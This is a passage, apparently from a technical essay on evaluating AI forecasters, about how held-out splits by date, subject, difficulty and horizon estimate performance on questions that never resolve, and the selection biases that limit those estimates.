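- The forecasts concern whether the model would succeed within three weeks. An unsolved conjecture may still be true, and nobody asked the model how likely each one was to be true.
- The model chose the problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. Choosing the highest estimates from a longer list favours problems that the model has overrated, so some overconfidence was to be expected.
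- The successes are not independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

An evaluator could instead ask for the probability that each conjecture is true, record the answers, and score those for conjectures that mathematicians later prove or disprove. No such results appear to exist yet, so this part of the check is a proposal.

In any subject, the questions that resolve will be an unusual sample of the target questions. Suppose a model gives 70% to each of 400 target questions, and 30 of them resolve within five years, 22 with the answer "yes". On those 30 the model looks well calibrated, because 73% of the events happened, and its Brier score is 0.20. But nobody knows the outcomes of the other 370, so the score on the whole set could be anywhere from 0.10 (if they were all "yes") to 0.47 (if they were all "no").

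To judge how strongly the resolved questions are selected, the evaluator can estimate at the start how likely each question is to resolve, and later train a classifier to tell the resolved questions from the rest. Questions that can resolve early only as "yes" need particular care, because they cause the same bias here as in an ordinary pool.

Some questions that people expected to be checkable also turn out not to be. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions because nobody could settle them as written, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, which estimates a rate of 3.9% for its own generated questions (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). A pool of 1,000 Metaculus questions would therefore include about 80 annulled ones, and an evaluator could compare the model's behaviour on those with its behaviour on the rest. Many of them were probably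 annulled because of careless wording, so they are only a rough stand-in for questions like the one about the fifty-year policy.

### When similar questions have different answers

A split can pass the classifier test and the behaviour test and still mislead. Suppose 300 hidden questions and 300 target questions all ask whether a regulation reduced some harm, with the same wording and mix of subjects. The model has learned to follow the experts, so it assigns 80% probability to whichever answer most of them favour. That answer is correct for 80% of the hidden questions but only 50% of the target questions.

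| | Hidden questions | Target questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy at telling the sets apart | 50% | 50% |
| Model's forecast for the answer that experts favour | 80% | 80% |
| Share of questions on which the experts are right | 80% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The classifier can't tell the held-out questions from the target questions because they are the same kind of question. The model also behaves the same way on both. Yet its Brier score is 0.18 worse on the target questions, where it does worse than it would by always answering 50%. No one would see this, because the target questions can't be checked.

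Experts may well be less reliable on questions that never resolve. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were wrong, and election forecasters find out every few years. Someone who predicts the fifty-year effects of a policy may never find out, so they can hold a mistaken view for a whole career.

The same failure occurs on questions that do resolve. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. On a question about a film's opening weekend, the published forecasts were all too high. Web searches returned those forecasts, and the models treated the few dissenting estimates as unlikely extremes. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, both with and without search. The researchers could identify these questions only because they knew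 the answers.

An evaluator can make this failure less likely by including resolved questions on which the experts were wrong. But choosing questions by their outcomes creates the same bias as choosing hard questions by realised error, and makes any forecaster who trusts experts look overconfident. A fairer method is to hold out a whole field whose experts had a poor record in an earlier period. This still differs from fields without answers, where experts have no known record.

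### What a split can refute

Because of this asymmetry, splits are much better for refuting a claim of robustness than for confirming one. Poor results on one properly held-out subject are enough to refute the claim that a forecaster stays reliable on unfamiliar subjects. In the biology experiment, the fine-tuned copies failed in this way, scoring worse than a constant 50% on two of the three areas left out of their training. There is little reason to trust a forecaster on unresolvable questions if it fails on resolved questions about a new subject.

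A small drop supports a much weaker conclusion, that one change did little harm to the forecaster's performance on questions that have answers. Igoe and colleagues note that their recalibration may be invalid if the questions change, and that it needs representative past outcomes from the area where people will use the model. Target questions lack such outcomes.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues argue that there is little evidence that doing well on current forecasting benchmarks produces a general forecasting ability. Polymarket's questions, for example, lean towards cryptocurrency prices and sport. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, similarly criticises benchmarks with questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. It adds that even superforecasters who do well in one field don't necessarily do well in others.

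Paleka and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can look good by gambling. Suppose an evenly balanced election will settle most questions in the hidden period, and each of the events they ask about has a 90% chance if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster that assumes the first candidate will win says 90% every time. It scores 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if not, so its expected score is 0.41, but it still has a half chance of beating the honest forecaster. With many forecasters in the comparison, the winner is likely to be one that gambled and was lucky.

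A split can therefore show no degradation because the forecaster guessed right about one event. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing on several separate periods, each with its own as-of date, so that one election or war can't decide the result.

Some evidence suggests that benchmark skill generalises. Paleka and colleagues themselves observe that ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, is full of dog breeds, yet models trained on it learned features that are useful elsewhere. They also say that some flaws may leave the ranking of models intact. In *FinForesight*, backtests closely matched live forecasts, so one kind of benchmark result carried over to real use, although only for financial forecasts a week ahead.

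The results by subject are less reassuring. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the models' average Brier Index with search ranged from 49.1 on culture, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, to 63.2 on health. Every model did worse with search in at least one of the nine subjects. Each subject had only 13 to 77 questions, so some of the spread is due to chance.

Accuracy didn't guarantee calibration either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly equal scores (58.4 and 57.5), but their ECEs were 0.058 and 0.110. With 287 questions, chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.06, so Astra's result is consistent with good calibration and Claude's probably isn't. A ranking by accuracy would not show this difference, which is the one that matters most to someone who plans to act on the probabilities.

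Paleka and colleagues' doubt is therefore a good reason to distrust an average score over a whole benchmark and to split the benchmark. Holding out a subject directly tests whether skill carries over to it. But the held-out subjects still come from the same platforms and databases, so even a good result doesn't remove the doubt about subjects those sources never cover. Xu and colleagues list calibration under such shifts among the problems future work has to solve.

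### The four kinds of split compared

The four kinds of split imitate different parts of the shift, and their estimates tend to err in different directions.

| Split | What it imitates | What it misses | Likely error in the estimated drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Answers that can't be in the training data | Unfamiliar subjects, long lead times | Usually too small. Can be too large if the test is run without search and the deployed forecaster has it |
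| Subject | Subjects on which nobody has scored the forecaster | Subjects that have no resolved questions anywhere | Too small if only the recalibration omits the subject. Possibly too large if pretraining omits it too |
| Difficulty | Thin or conflicting evidence | Questions that no expert can settle | Too large with raw Brier scores, too small with scores relative to the market |
| Horizon | Distance in time between forecast and outcome | Changes that take decades | Probably too small, because the longest lead times are a few years at most |

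For the subject split, the direction depends on which of the three holdout levels the evaluator chose. Leaving a subject out of fine-tuning probably matches the target questions most closely.

The difficulty split is the hardest to interpret, because its result depends heavily on how the evaluator defines a hard question. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studied systems that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on easy questions to keep the risk of error below a chosen limit, then applied it to hard ones. Under one definition of difficulty, the system declined every hard question, so it looked perfectly safe. When they used a separate reference model's score to decide which questions were hard, the system answered some of them, and its risk was 0.233 for a Qwen model,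 well above the limit.

A split by horizon could also overstate the drop in scores. If scores recover at the longest distances, as they did in the strategy game, the drop measured at a middle distance may be larger than the drop further out. Vintage models make it possible to test horizons of decades, but their general weakness could inflate the measured drop.

Adding up the drops from all four splits can give the wrong total. Questions with long lead times are often also harder and on different subjects, so the sum can count one difference twice. The sum can also be too small if the differences compound, as in the invented example of date and subject. Holding out questions that differ in several ways at once avoids both problems but leaves few questions to score.

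### What no split can reproduce

Every hidden question has been resolved, and no way of dividing the pool can change that. Let $X$ stand for everything the evaluator has recorded about a question, such as its subject, difficulty and lead time. Let $R$ be 1 if the question resolves and 0 if it never does, and let $S$ be the forecaster's score. A split estimates

$$E[S \mid X, R=1],$$

and the evaluator wants

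$$E[S \mid X, R=0].$$

Weighting the hidden questions by the classifier's output makes their mixture of $X$ match that of the target questions. The two averages are then equal only if questions that resolve are no easier or harder than questions with the same $X$ that never resolve. No experiment can test this assumption fully, because nobody observes $S$ when $R$ is 0. Scoring the few target questions that eventually resolve doesn't solve this, because those questions then belong to the group with $R = 1$.

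The assumption may not hold. Suppose two questions ask whether raising the minimum wage reduced employment in two different countries. The first resolves because the country can be compared with a neighbouring region that kept its old wage, while the second never resolves because no such comparison exists. The comparison that settles the first question probably also gave forecasters better evidence beforehand, so they will do better on it than on the second.

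Hiding the outcome of a resolved question also leaves in place what people learned from earlier, similar questions. A model that forecasts an election after its cutoff has read decades of commentary by people whose earlier election forecasts turned out right or wrong. Writing about a question that has never had an answer contains no such lessons, and an evaluator can't reproduce this lack of feedback by hiding the outcome of a resolved question.

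Some target questions have no correct answer. Three of the conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed were not clear true-or-false questions, though the model had given each at least a 50% chance of being settled. Khaitan and colleagues removed them from the analysis because they couldn't be scored. Any evaluator building a hidden part has to remove such questions too, so a split can't measure whether a forecaster recognises that a question has no answer.
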